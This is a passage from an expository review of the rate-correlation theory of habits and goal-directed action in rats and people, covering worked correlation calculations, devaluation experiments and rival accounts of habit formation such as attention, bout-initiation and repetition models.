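BD is the penalty for presses that follow other presses too soon. The table uses 20-second samples to compare a one-minute interval schedule with a ratio schedule on which each press has the same chance of success. The figures follow from the schedules' rules, not from Perez and Dickinson's simulations.

| Presses per minute | Chance of a pellet per press | Correlation, 1-minute interval | Correlation, ratio |
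|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 1 in 21 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

At 10 presses a minute, the ratio schedule gives nearly three times the correlation of the interval schedule, although a press is equally likely to be rewarded on both. This comparison corresponds to the arrangement in the 1983 yoking experiment that matched the probability of reward. The theory also fits the arrangement that matched reward rate. A ratio rat that earns one pellet a minute from 20 presses has a correlation of 0.22. An interval rat that earns one pellet a minute from 10 presses has a correlation of about 0.11, even though each of its presses is twice as likely to be rewarded. In both arrangements, the ratio rats have the higher correlation, and it was their pressing that fell after devaluation.

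Among ratio schedules, a higher probability of reward still gives a higher correlation, so the theory predicts stronger goal-directed control on a ratio of 5 than on a ratio of 20 if the pattern of pressing is otherwise the same. Its predictions differ from those of associative and reinforcement-learning accounts when different kinds of schedule have the same probability of reward. The correlation also depends on how fast the animal presses. At two presses a minute, the interval schedule gives a correlation of 0.48, more than twice that of the ratio of 20 in the 1983 example, so animals that press slowly on an interval schedule should be strongly goal-directed.

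The choice of 20-second samples matters because the difference between the two schedules' correlations depends on sample length. With one-second samples and 10 presses a minute, the interval schedule's correlation would be 0.28 and the ratio schedule's would still be 0.30. Very short samples measure contiguity, because on both schedules a pellet can arrive only in a second that contains a press. With two-minute samples, the interval schedule's correlation would fall to 0.04. The model can therefore explain the schedule effect only if animals count their responses and rewards over periods much longer than the gap between a press and its pellet. The 1983 experiment gives no independent evidence of how long those periods are.

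A single memory also gives an imprecise estimate of the long-run correlation. When the true value is close to zero, correlations from 20 independent samples typically vary by about 0.2 in either direction, which is as large as the difference between 0.11 and 0.30. Successive memories share all but one of their samples, and a 40-minute session contains only six memories with no samples in common. Without averaging, an interval schedule would often produce a correlation typical of a ratio schedule, and vice versa. With averaging, the difference should emerge over several sessions, though individual animals will still vary.

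The counts depend on what an animal treats as one response. Killeen points out in the abstract that effective conditioning requires the experimenter's definition of a response to correlate with the animal's. If a rat treats a rapid burst of presses as a single action, it does not experience the correlation calculated from individual presses.

### Habit strength and total response strength

The correlation controls only the goal-directed part of behaviour. Alongside it, a habit system strengthens or weakens the response after each press, according to whether a pellet follows at once. The preprint and the published article describe this system differently. The 2019 abstract puts habitual responding under the control of the probability of contiguous reward. The 2020 abstract instead gives control to the "total prediction error", and the word "total" matters because the error takes both systems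 into account. Let h be habit strength, α a learning rate, and R equal to 1 if the press earned a pellet and 0 if it did not. In its simplest form, the rule is

change in h = α[R − (g + h)]

Goal-directed strength therefore slows the growth of habit. If α is 0.1 and h starts at zero, a pellet adds 0.07 to h when g is 0.3, but 0.09 when g is 0.1. An animal with a weaker belief acquires the habit faster because it expects the pellet less.

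On most schedules, unrewarded presses far outnumber rewarded ones. If the learning rate were the same for both, the total strength g + h would settle near the probability of reward, which is only 0.09 on a ratio of 11. A strong habit can therefore develop on such a schedule only if the learning rate is lower for unrewarded presses than for rewarded ones.

The two strengths add up, and an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, S, converts the total into a probability of responding:

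before devaluation: P(response) = S(g + h)
after devaluation: P(response) = S(h)

Devaluation sets the goal-directed term to zero at once because the animal no longer wants the outcome. It doesn't change the habit strength, h, since no pellet has followed a press in the meantime. The full model adds the two strengths together before the curve turns them into behaviour, so an experimenter can't work out each system's share by subtracting one press rate from the other. The earlier example of a rat that makes seven presses a minute from desire and three from habit is therefore a simplification.

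A hypothetical calculation shows how much the curve can matter. Suppose that a ratio animal and an interval animal both have a total strength of 0.8, with a g of 0.30 for the ratio animal and 0.11 for the interval animal. Habit then supplies 0.50 and 0.69. Take the curve

S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5)))

Before devaluation, both animals have a 95% chance of responding at each opportunity. Afterwards, the chance falls to 50% for the ratio animal and 87% for the interval animal. A small experiment would probably detect only the larger drop, and the experimenter would report goal-directed action in the ratio group and habit in the interval group. But both animals' behaviour is a mixture of the two, and their goal-directed strengths differ by only 0.19.

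### Steady responding and long training

Dickinson's theory also explains why an action can become a habit after long training on an unchanged schedule. An animal new to the lever presses in irregular bouts and wanders off between them, so some stretches of time contain many presses and pellets and others contain few of either. With practice, it presses faster and more regularly. Pellets still depend on presses, but the animal no longer has the slow periods in which it could learn that fewer presses bring fewer pellets.

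The ratio formula above shows how much the correlation depends on variation in pressing. Take a rat that averages 10 presses in each 20-second sample on a random ratio of 20. If the count typically varies between 4 and 16 (a standard deviation of 6), the correlation is about 0.40. If it typically varies between 7 and 13, the correlation is 0.21, and between 8 and 12 it is roughly 0.14. If the rat pressed exactly 10 times in every sample, there would be no variation in pressing to correlate with reward.

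Pauses, by contrast, raise the correlation, even on an interval schedule. At 10 presses a minute on a one-minute interval, continuous random pressing gives a correlation of 0.11. If the rat does nothing in a quarter of the samples, the correlation rises to roughly 0.27. This figure ignores the pellet that is probably waiting when the rat returns. The correlation rises because the idle samples contain neither presses nor pellets, and a rat that presses steadily lacks such samples.

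As the correlation declines, habit strength (h) replaces goal-directed strength (g) with little change in the rate of pressing. Suppose the total strength has settled at 0.8 and g then falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The total dips at first, so each pellet produces a larger prediction error, and h grows until the total returns to 0.8. Devaluation would then reduce pressing much less than before.

On this view, practice matters because it makes behaviour uniform, not because it adds more presses. Manusky and colleagues' mice lost their sensitivity to devaluation between two and seven days of training on a 30-second interval schedule, as the theory predicts if their pressing became steadier over those days. A theory in which habits grow with repetition alone predicts the same loss. Telling the two theories apart would require animals that press the same amount but differ in how steadily they press.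 The model also makes predictions about choices between two actions, delayed outcomes and free rewards, which need separate experiments.

### Extinction and the survival of beliefs

The two systems diverge in extinction. Pressing fades, but the model predicts that the rat still believes that presses produce pellets. Once the last pellet has dropped out of memory, step 5 leaves g unchanged until another pellet arrives.

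The memory takes 400 seconds to clear after the last pellet, and g can still change during that time. If the rat keeps pressing at its old pace, the memory gains samples with many presses and no pellets, which tends to lower the correlation. If pressing falls quickly, presses and pellets decline together, which raises the correlation. Once the memory has cleared, g stays fixed, and any further decline in pressing has to come from the habit system.

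That decline can take habit strength, h, below zero. In the example with a total strength of 0.8 and a g of 0.3, every unrewarded press produces a negative prediction error, so h falls until it reaches −0.3 and the total is zero. The animal then stops pressing because the negative habit strength cancels g, even though its belief that pressing earns reward is intact.

The theory needs a rule for an empty memory, because the Pearson coefficient is undefined when every outcome count is zero. Perez and Dickinson could have let g decay, but the theory would then have predicted that extinction destroys goal-directed control. Robert Rescorla's experiments support their decision not to. Rescorla (1993) trained rats to press levers and pull chains for pellets and sugar solution in the presence of signals such as a noise or a light. Earlier studies had shown separately that extinction preserves response-outcome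 and signal-outcome associations, so he examined both in the same animals. The response-outcome association persisted. He then explored whether extinction changes the link between signal and response so that the signal inhibits the response. Such an inhibitory link resembles the negative habit strength in the model.

It is hard to show that an association has survived extinction, because a rat that has stopped pressing cannot press any less after devaluation. Devaluation also takes several days of pairing the food with illness. Extinguished responses often recover with time, so the association might have weakened in extinction and come back during those days. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, set out to address this timing problem.

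In the first of four experiments, Rescorla kept the rats responding by replacing the outcomes instead of withholding them. For eight days, 16 rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, earning pellets for one response and sugar solution for the other. For the next eight days, both responses earned a solution of the carbohydrate polycose instead. He then paired either the pellets or the sugar solution with illness over ten days and tested the rats without any outcomes. They made the response that had originally earned the devalued food less often (p < 0.05), although it had since earned only polycose.

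To find out whether old learning had returned in the meantime, Rescorla gave the same rats a second task. For the first eight days, one of two other responses, a nose-poke and a handle pull, earned polycose and the other earned nothing. For the next eight, he reversed them. If time had fully restored the early learning, the rats should have gone back to the response rewarded in the first phase. At the test, they still preferred the more recently rewarded response (p < 0.01), but its share of their responses had fallen from 89% to 77%, so some recovery, or some forgetting of the reversal, had taken place. From the four experiments, Rescorla concluded that the original associations had stayed fully functional throughout.

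Replacing an outcome poses a slightly different problem for the rate-correlation model than withholding it does. The rats went on earning food in the second phase, so a memory that pooled every kind of food would have kept updating g. The model can explain the result only if the animal keeps a separate count for each outcome, so that its belief about pellets doesn't change when pellets stop and polycose arrives instead. The experiment also can't show that rate correlation created the belief. Rescorla's main phases used only one-minute interval schedules, and the rats had several responses available, which tends to keep behaviour goal-directed. The results do count against any theory in which unrewarded responses erase what the animal knows about the outcome.

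### What the model leaves out

Perez and Dickinson acknowledge that their model does not include control by stimuli. This is a considerable omission for a theory of habit, since a habit is by definition a response that the situation triggers. In the model, h is a general readiness to respond that does not record which sights or sounds were present during training. The 2018 chapter proposes that the training context elicits habits either directly or through a sensory expectation of the reward, but the equations do not represent either route.

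Gremel and Costa's mice were sensitive to devaluation in their ratio chamber but not in their interval chamber. A model with one value of g and one of h for each response would not predict this difference, because it would combine the two experiences into a single strength. It could explain the difference if each chamber had its own memory and its own pair of strengths, but it would then also have to explain how an animal decides which memory belongs to which situation.

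The other omission they acknowledge is the lasting difference in response rates between ratio and interval schedules. Early in training, the model reproduces the difference because the higher correlation gives the ratio animal more total strength. But the habit system learns from the total prediction error, so it gradually makes up for whatever strength the goal-directed system lacks. When presses are equally likely to succeed on both schedules, total strength approaches the same level on each and the difference in rate disappears. Interval schedules also reward presses more often after long pauses, which could keep the rates apart by strengthening slow pressing however long training lasts. The model can't capture this effect because it has no term for the pause before a response.

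## Tests of the theory and rival explanations

The 1983 yoking experiment compared ratio schedules with interval schedules, which differ in more than the correlation between response rate and reward rate. A stricter test uses only interval schedules and varies just the correlation. *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation* (Garr, Bushra and colleagues, 2019) reports two such tests with rats on random-interval schedules.

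In the first experiment, the correlation between the rate of pressing and the rate of reward was strong for some rats and weak for others. Rate-correlation theory predicts that devaluing the food should reduce pressing more in the rats with the strong correlation, but both groups were goal-directed. The second experiment repeated the comparison on schedules that delivered food less often, and neither group was sensitive to devaluation. The frequency of reward, rather than the correlation, predicted whether the rats were goal-directed.

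However, both experiments may have been poorly suited to detecting an effect of the correlation. If goal-directed control was near its maximum on the rich schedules and near its minimum on the lean ones, a difference between the groups would have been hard to detect. A schedule of intermediate richness would provide a more sensitive test.

Richer interval schedules also produce higher correlations, which a defender of the theory could use to explain the effect of reward frequency. By the interval formula above, a rat that presses 10 times a minute has a correlation of 0.28 on a 15-second interval and 0.11 on a one-minute interval. But if the correlation explained the effect, the rats with strong and weak correlations should have differed as well. The effect of reward frequency is also unsettled. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats were sensitive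 to devaluation on a 90-second interval schedule and insensitive on a 15-second one, the reverse of what Garr and colleagues' results would suggest.

The timing of reward also matters. DeRusso and others compared fixed with random intervals in 2010. According to Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, DeRusso's group attributed habits on random-interval schedules to uncertainty and to the longer delay between responses and reward. In their fourth experiment, Garr and colleagues found that goal-directed control emerged sooner and was stronger on fixed intervals than on random ones.

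This last result is weaker evidence against rate correlation than it seems. Animals on a fixed-interval schedule learn to press mostly towards the end of the interval. Suppose a rat on a one-minute fixed interval makes 0, 2 and 10 presses in successive 20-second samples and gets its pellet in the third. The correlation across those samples is 0.98, even though pressing faster would hardly increase pellets per hour. Presses also come closer in time to the pellet on this schedule, so contiguity and a correlation calculated over short samples both predict the result.

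### An interval schedule that does not reward pauses

Ordinary interval schedules combine a flat feedback function with extra reward for long pauses. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, separated the two with a schedule that keeps the flat function but sets the chance of reward from the rat's recent pace, so that a single long pause makes little difference. The chance that the next press earns a pellet is

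P = t/(mT)

where T is the scheduled interval between rewards and t is the time that the rat took over its last m pauses. Pérez and colleagues set m to 50.

With an interval of 30 seconds and pauses of 2 seconds, t is 100 seconds and the chance of reward is 6.7%. If the rat responds twice as fast, the chance halves, so it still earns one pellet every 30 seconds. If it instead lengthens one of the 50 pauses to 20 seconds, t rises to 118 seconds and the chance to only 7.9%. On an ordinary 30-second random-interval schedule, the chance of reward after a 20-second pause would be 49%.

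The experiment used 36 rats in three groups of 12. For ten sessions, the first group worked on a random-ratio 20 schedule, the second on the regulated schedule, and the third on a random-ratio 10 schedule. For the next ten sessions, the third group switched to an ordinary random-interval schedule. Yoking matched the reward rates of the regulated and interval groups to that of the ratio-20 group.

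In the first phase, the ratio-10 rats pressed faster than the ratio-20 rats, which confirmed that the chance of reward affects response rate. The regulated and ratio-20 groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.17). In the second phase, the rats on the ordinary interval schedule pressed more slowly than those on the ratio schedule (p < 0.01) and those on the regulated schedule (p = 0.03). Rewarded pauses on the ordinary interval schedule were 3.3 seconds longer than the rats' average pause, but on the other two schedules they were shorter than average.

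Extra reward for pausing can therefore account for the slower pressing on ordinary interval schedules, and the flat feedback function seems to contribute little. However, the degrees of freedom show that the analysis treated three sessions from each rat as if they came from different rats, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate. Earlier studies also conflict with each other. Dawson and Dickinson (1990) found that rats pulled a chain faster on a ratio schedule than on a regulated one, but they had only three sets of yoked rats. Tanno and Sakagami (2008) found similar lever-press rates on the two schedules in four rats.

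This evidence does not show which schedule produces habits. Pérez and colleagues measured how fast the rats pressed but did not devalue the food. The regulated rats might therefore have pressed at the same rate as the ratio rats for different reasons. Devaluing the food after regulated training would show whether the flat feedback function produces habits when pausing brings no extra food.

### Overall and local correlations

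The results look like a problem for rate-correlation theory, since rats pressed no more under a steep feedback function than under a flat one. Dickinson, who proposed the theory, was one of the experimenters. In reply, the team distinguishes the correlation a schedule makes possible from the one a rat experiences.

Tanno and Sakagami calculated an overall correlation between each session's average response rate and reward rate, and found that it was higher on the ratio schedule than on either interval schedule. Pérez and colleagues calculated local correlations from short samples within each session, the way the model assumes a rat does. By the end of the second phase, these were close to zero in all three groups and did not differ significantly (p = 0.41). By this measure, the ratio rats did not experience a higher correlation that could have made them press faster.

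The theory predicts such a decline once rats press quickly and steadily. The ratio-10 rats pressed fastest. Early in training, their correlation was higher than that of the ratio-20 rats (p = 0.02), but it soon fell to around zero. Pérez and colleagues suggest that the chain-pulling rats in the 1990 study may have responded less evenly, perhaps because of the switch that held the chain, and so kept experiencing the correlation.

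This is a reasonable reply, but nobody measured how evenly those rats pulled. The distinction also makes the theory harder to test, because its predictions depend on how long the samples are and how many a rat remembers. If experimenters choose these values after seeing the data, the theory could fit almost any difference between schedules. The reply helps explain Garr and colleagues' results only if the correlation their rats computed differed from the one the experimenters manipulated.

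In a 2006 rat study described by Pérez and colleagues, Phil Reed tried to make the correlation easier to experience by using an interval schedule with linear feedback. This schedule still rewards long pauses, but faster pressing also shortens the wait for reward, as on a ratio schedule. The two schedules produced similar rates of pressing when the lever was stiff and the rats pressed slowly, but the ratio schedule produced faster pressing when the lever was light.

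In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed later combined the linear-feedback schedule with devaluation in people. Students played an investment game in which each press of the space bar cost one unit of a fictitious currency and some presses returned 40 units. They alternated between two countries with separate currencies while counting backwards in sevens, which made it harder to work out verbal rules. Reed then told them that one currency had fallen to a thousandth of its value, and the students continued to invest without seeing any returns.

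The linear-feedback schedule sets the required interval as

interval = (i/n) × b

where i is the time since the last reward, n is the number of presses in that time and b is the equivalent ratio. With b at 60, a player who presses once a second faces an interval of 60 seconds, and one who presses twice a second faces 30 seconds.

Reed assigned each of 150 students to one of three schedules: a ratio of 60, a plain 45-second interval, or linear feedback. Devaluation reduced overall pressing only on the ratio schedule. With linear feedback, it reduced only presses made within a second of the previous one (p = 0.024). On the plain interval schedule, it did not reliably reduce either measure.

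Another experiment with 200 students tested whether people have to experience the correlation. Before the main game, one group with linear feedback earned returns by varying its pace, and another by keeping a steady pace. Devaluation later reduced overall pressing in the varied-pace group and in a ratio group, but not reliably in the steady-pace group. This result is the best support for the theory among these experiments, because the two linear-feedback groups had the same schedule and differed only in their earlier training.

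Reed's evidence is not conclusive. The results for the steady group (p = 0.065) and a plain interval group (p = 0.063) both narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Reed checked that students had mastered the first task by timing how quickly they earned returns, but this does not show that one group's pace remained more variable in the main game. He also cites Garr and colleagues' analyses as evidence that the correlation matters, although Garr and colleagues conclude that it does not determine goal-directed control.

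### Extended training

Local correlations near zero on a ratio schedule are another problem for the theory. If the correlation sustains goal-directed control, rats on a ratio schedule should eventually press out of habit too.

The best-known evidence that long training produces habits is Christopher Adams's 1982 report that such training made rats' lever pressing insensitive to devaluation. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and people, but later results are much less consistent than that suggests.

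In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested the opposite hypothesis, that goal-directed control grows with training. They trained rats on random and fixed ratios. Early in training, the groups differed in how close in time their presses were to food, but they showed equal goal-directed control, which appeared to increase with training. Vandaele and colleagues also found that rats on a fixed ratio of 5, with the lever always present, were still sensitive to devaluation after 43 sessions, in which they could have earned up to 1,290 rewards (30 per session).

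Results from random-interval schedules also differ in how sensitivity to devaluation changes with training. Manusky and colleagues' mice lost their sensitivity between two and seven days on the final schedule, but in Garr and colleagues' 2019 experiments, rats became goal-directed after extensive training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats were insensitive to devaluation after two or eight sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after extended training.

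Rate-correlation theory has most trouble explaining animals that begin insensitive and become goal-directed. Early pressing is irregular, so the correlation should be highest at the start. A rat on a lean schedule may need many sessions to learn what its presses produce, in which case its early insensitivity would reflect ignorance of the outcome rather than a habit.

Elizabeth Tricomi and others reported the main positive result in people in 2009. Participants who had trained for three days on an interval schedule kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those who had trained for one day pressed less. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and others reported five failures to produce habits by overtraining, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Eva Pool and others later varied the amount of training across four laboratories, following a preregistered plan, and found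 no overall effect. An exploratory analysis suggested that more training made behaviour more habitual in people who reported less stress, but this needs a separate test.

Laboratory evidence for an overtraining effect in humans is weak. A few days of training may be too little to make key presses habitual, or people may think about what the experimenter wants whenever the situation changes. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence would still be weak if either were true.

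### A signal for every trial

Everyday habits usually have a trigger, such as a ringing phone, but a rat in a standard experiment has a lever available throughout the session. Vandaele and colleagues therefore built a trigger into the task by inserting the lever into the chamber only at the start of each trial. After five presses, the lever withdrew and the rat received either a grain pellet or a little sugar solution. Each session had 30 trials, a minute apart.

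Rats that worked for sugar soon became insensitive to devaluation. In one experiment with five rats per group, tested at points over 43 sessions, they pressed about as much after eating their fill of sugar as after eating their fill of pellets. The rats took in more calories from the pellets, so general fullness might have hidden a difference. The researchers repeated the test in 11 rats with an unsweetened solution of equal calories as the comparison food, and devaluation again had no reliable effect after 5 or 15 sessions.

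The ten rats that had stayed sensitive to devaluation for 43 sessions worked for the same sugar solution, also at five presses per reward, but their lever was always present. Rats on a ratio schedule can therefore be either sensitive or insensitive to devaluation, depending on how the trials are arranged. However, the two groups came from separate experiments, and the researchers report no direct statistical test of whether the devaluation effects differed.

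The results for pellets were mixed. Rats that worked for pellets in signalled trials stayed sensitive to satiety, but neither an aversion to the pellets nor free pellets between trials reduced their pressing. Vandaele and colleagues suspect that general fullness produced the satiety effect, and they acknowledge that the free pellets may not have weakened the contingency enough.

Rate-correlation theory makes different predictions here depending on whether the rat counts the time without a lever. If it does, a typical 20-second sample contains either five presses and one reward or no presses and no reward. The correlation is then close to 1, and the rat should be strongly goal-directed. If the rat counts only the time when the lever is present, every completed trial has the same five presses and one reward, so there is no variation to learn from and a habit should develop. The published model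 has no rule for choosing between these counts, so the result cannot count as a success for it.

With signalled trials, the rats also started pressing sooner, pressed faster and more regularly, and after a few sessions almost never checked the food tray before completing the five presses. These changes are signs of a practised routine, whereas insensitivity to devaluation alone is not. Vandaele and colleagues argue that interval schedules may make animals insensitive to devaluation merely by weakening what they know about the outcome, and they question whether anyone has directly demonstrated a stimulus-response habit in rodents.

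### Predictable rewards and attention

Eric Thrailkill, Mark Bouton and their co-workers explain habits by a loss of attention. On their account, an animal stops attending to its behaviour once the situation reliably predicts reward, and behaviour without attention becomes habitual. The idea comes from the Pearce-Hall model of Pavlovian learning, in which attention to a cue depends on how surprising the last outcome was. In simple form,

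attention = |reward received − reward expected|

If reward follows the cue every time, the expectation approaches 1 and attention approaches 0. If reward follows the cue at random half the time, the expectation settles around 0.5, so every trial brings a surprise of about 0.5 and attention persists.

Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, trained rats to press a lever for food that was available only during a tone. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the experiments. With a 30-second tone and a 30-second random-interval schedule, the rats stayed goal-directed even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although roughly 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the lever is always available. With an eight-minute tone, the rats did develop a habit.

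The longer tones differed from the short ones in how reliably they brought reward, as well as in duration. Every longer tone brought at least one pellet, whereas only half of the short tones did. To separate these factors, the researchers kept the tone at 30 seconds and guaranteed one group a pellet in every tone, while another earned pellets in half of them. Both groups had the same total number of rewarded presses. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the second group. Later experiments with six-second tones gave the same result.

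If a rat includes the time between tones when calculating the correlation between pressing and reward, rate-correlation theory predicts that rats rewarded in half of the tones will be less goal-directed than rats rewarded in every tone. Suppose that tones occupy a quarter of the samples, that the rat presses equally often in each tone and never outside it, and that a rewarded tone brings one pellet. The correlation is then 1 when every tone is rewarded and about 0.65 when half of them are. However, the rats rewarded in half of the tones were more goal-directed.

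Attention does not fully explain how cues affect habits. When lever insertion was the signal, rats developed habits whether reward followed every trial or only half of them. Bouton suggests that lever insertion is a more noticeable signal and that unrewarded trials weaken it less, but acknowledges that the difference is not fully understood. In *Stimulus control of habits*, cues also produced insensitivity to devaluation in rats trained with two levers, an arrangement that usually favours goal-directed action.

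The account is harder to extend to tasks without cues. Pellets on a random interval schedule arrive at unpredictable times, which should hold the rat's attention, yet these schedules favour habits. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* points out this puzzle, and its main result is consistent with a role for attention. The chamber itself may act as a cue, since the rat can count on earning food in every session even if it cannot tell when. But this is equally true on ratio schedules, where rats have stayed goal-directed through long training. The account still has to explain why ratio schedules hold attention better.

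Bouton also objects that habit learning in Pérez and Dickinson's model replaces the capacity for goal-directed control. In his laboratory's experiments, unexpected rewards or a move to a different context restored goal-directed behaviour. He concludes that habit learning inhibits goal-directed control in a particular context without erasing it, much as extinction suppresses a response without destroying what the animal has learned. Moving a rat to a different chamber gives it no new experience of the correlation between pressing and food, so the model also leaves out this effect of context.

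### Habits at the start of a bout

Rats and people often respond in bouts, making several quick responses and then pausing. Reed proposes that starting a bout is a habit, which depends on how much reward the context has provided, and that the later responses in the bout are goal-directed. On this account, every schedule produces a mixture of habitual and goal-directed responses, but ratio schedules produce longer bouts.

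Suppose a ratio rat and an interval rat earn food at the same rate and each start four bouts a minute. The ratio rat makes five presses per bout, or 20 a minute, and the interval rat makes two, or eight a minute. If complete devaluation removed every press after the first in a bout, both would fall to four presses a minute, a drop of 80% for the ratio rat and 50% for the interval rat. An experimenter would therefore see a larger effect after ratio training. Unlike rate-correlation theory, this account predicts which responses should disappear.

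Reed tested the prediction in the investment game, counting a press as the start of a new bout if it came more than a second after the previous one. Devaluation reduced presses within bouts but had no reliable effect on the number of bouts, both for 25 students on a ratio of 25 and for 25 students on a 15-second interval. Two experiments with 120 students each extended this pattern to ratios of 10, 30 and 60 and to intervals of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. On the 60-second interval, devaluation did not reliably reduce overall pressing, but across the three interval groups combined it slightly reduced presses within bouts (p = 0.048).

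The pattern was consistent, but the one-second limit could have helped produce it. If a player who has lost interest in a currency begins to wait slightly over a second between presses, presses that would have counted as part of a bout are counted as new starts. These extra starts could hide a real decline in how often the player returns to the task. Reed also analysed the two kinds of response separately, which does not show directly that devaluation affects them differently.

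The signalled trials in Vandaele and colleagues' experiments are a difficult case for this account. Four of the five presses in each trial came after the first, so they should have been goal-directed and declined when the rats had eaten their fill of sugar, but the rats kept completing the sequences. Reed could answer that a well-practised sequence becomes a single response with one start, but then the number of presses in a bout would no longer show how much of the behaviour is goal-directed.

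### Repetition without reward values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig gave the theory that habits grow from repetition a mathematical form in 2019. In their model, the strength H of a habit changes according to what the animal does in a situation:

new H = old H + α(a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the animal makes the response and 0 if it does something else, and α is a learning rate. Reward does not appear in the equation, so it affects the habit only indirectly, by giving the animal a reason to repeat the response.

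Over time, habit strength (H) approaches the proportion of occasions on which the animal responds. If a rat on a ratio schedule presses in 40% of one-second slots and a rat on an interval schedule presses in 20%, their habit strengths settle at about 0.4 and 0.2. A theory based on repetition alone therefore predicts a stronger habit under the ratio schedule, which is the opposite of the 1983 result.

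The model explains the schedule effect with an additional component, an arbiter that sets the weight of each system. The arbiter gives goal-directed control more weight when outcomes depend strongly on actions, as they do on a ratio schedule. Critics could therefore object that this explanation comes from an added assumption about arbitration and not from the theory's account of habit. The arbiter's measure of dependence also plays much the same role as rate correlation in Dickinson's theory, so researchers cannot use the 1983 result to choose between the two theories.

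Results from signalled tasks are more informative. In the experiments with six-second tones, the two groups had equal numbers of rewarded trials, so the rats that earned food in half of the tones had about twice as many trials in all. These rats had more chances to repeat the response, and it produced food less reliably, yet they remained goal-directed while the other group developed a habit. Both the repetition rule and the arbiter seem to predict the reverse. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues found that behaviour remained goal-directed on ratio schedules, which is easier to explain, but only if the arbiter outweighs a habit that keeps getting stronger.

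The evidence that repetition causes habits is better in people because of Nebe and colleagues' experiments on frequent choice. Those experiments do not explain why rats that repeat a response hundreds of times on a ratio schedule so often remain sensitive to the food's value.

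## Training with a choice between two actions

Most of the rats in the experiments described so far pressed one lever to earn one food. Rats that earn two foods with two different actions often remain goal-directed for much longer. In a series of experiments reported from 1985 onwards, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla taught rats two actions that earned different foods, devalued one of the foods and tested the rats without rewards. Even after extensive training, the rats cut back on the action that had earned the devalued food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites a classic experiment of this design as evidence that long training often fails to produce a habit.

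A rat trained on two actions instead of one eats two foods, divides its time between two tasks and may have to choose between the actions at the test. Yutaka Kosaki and Anthony Dickinson separated some of these factors in an experiment published in 2010.

### Two levers, or one lever and free food

In the design Perez and Dickinson describe, hungry rats in the choice group had two levers available at the same time, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution. Both levers worked on random-interval schedules averaging 60 seconds. The second group had a single lever, which earned one of the foods on the same kind of schedule. The other food arrived just as often whatever these rats did, so both groups ate both foods in the chamber, but only the choice group earned both.

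After 20 sessions, the experimenters gave the rats an aversion to one food and tested them in extinction. Rats trained with a choice pressed much less on the lever that had earned the devalued food. Rats trained with one lever pressed about as much whether the experimenters had devalued the earned food or the free one. The single-lever group is essential because 20 sessions on an interval schedule do not always produce a habit. Perez and Dickinson cite another study from 2010, by Jonkman and others, in which rats were still sensitive to devaluation after that much training.

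Having two levers at the test could itself have produced this result. It gives a rat a reason to consider what each lever brings, and even a mild preference for one food could shift most of its presses to the lever that had earned that food. Kosaki and Dickinson therefore also tested the choice-trained rats with only one lever in the chamber. These rats still pressed less if the lever had earned the devalued food. Both groups faced a single lever and no rewards in this test, so the difference between them must have come from their training.

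Besides having a choice, the choice rats also responded more slowly than the single-lever rats, so they had less practice on each lever. If repetition builds habits, less practice could have delayed the habit.

### How switching could maintain the correlation

Rate-correlation theory explains the choice rats' sensitivity by their movement between the levers. When a rat has only one lever, steady pressing lowers the correlation between its rates of pressing and reward. A rat with two levers stops pressing the left one while it works on the right one, and it earns none of the left lever's food during that time. These gaps recur even after extensive practice, so the correlation stays high for both levers.

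In the simplified example below, a rat alternates between two levers, switching after each 20-second sample. The left lever delivers food in samples 1 and 5, and the right lever in samples 2 and 6. The last two columns compare the right lever delivering sugar with it delivering the same grain pellets as the left lever.

| Sample | Presses on the left lever | Grain pellets, right lever earns sugar | Grain pellets, both levers earn grain |
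|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with left presses | | 0.71 | 0.00 |

When the right lever earns sugar, grain arrives only while the rat is at the left lever, and the correlation is 0.71. When both levers earn grain, it arrives just as often while the rat is away from the left lever, and the correlation is zero. The theory therefore predicts that a choice between two levers will not prevent habits if both earn the same food.

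Peter Holland had already reported evidence for this in the second experiment of a 2004 study. He trained two groups of rats on two responses under interval schedules. In one group the responses earned different foods, and in the other they earned the same food. After extended training, devaluation reduced responding only in the group with different foods.

Perez and Dickinson also simulated the choice experiment. They gave their simulated rats a 10% chance of switching levers each second because the rats in the 2010 data had switched every 10 seconds on average. In the simulation, goal-directed strength still contributed substantially to responding after habit strength had reached its maximum.

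At this switching rate, the gaps are much less distinct than in the table. An average visit lasts only half a sample, and under the simulation's rule, just 7% of samples would contain no time at the left lever. Most of the variation must come from differences in how long the rat spends there, typically between 4 and 16 of the 20 seconds. If the left lever's interval keeps running while the rat is away, a pellet may also be waiting when it returns, even if it then stays only briefly, which weakens the correlation further. The theory would make a more distinctive prediction for rats that stay at each lever for a minute or two, since their samples would look more like those in the table.

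### Telling the foods apart

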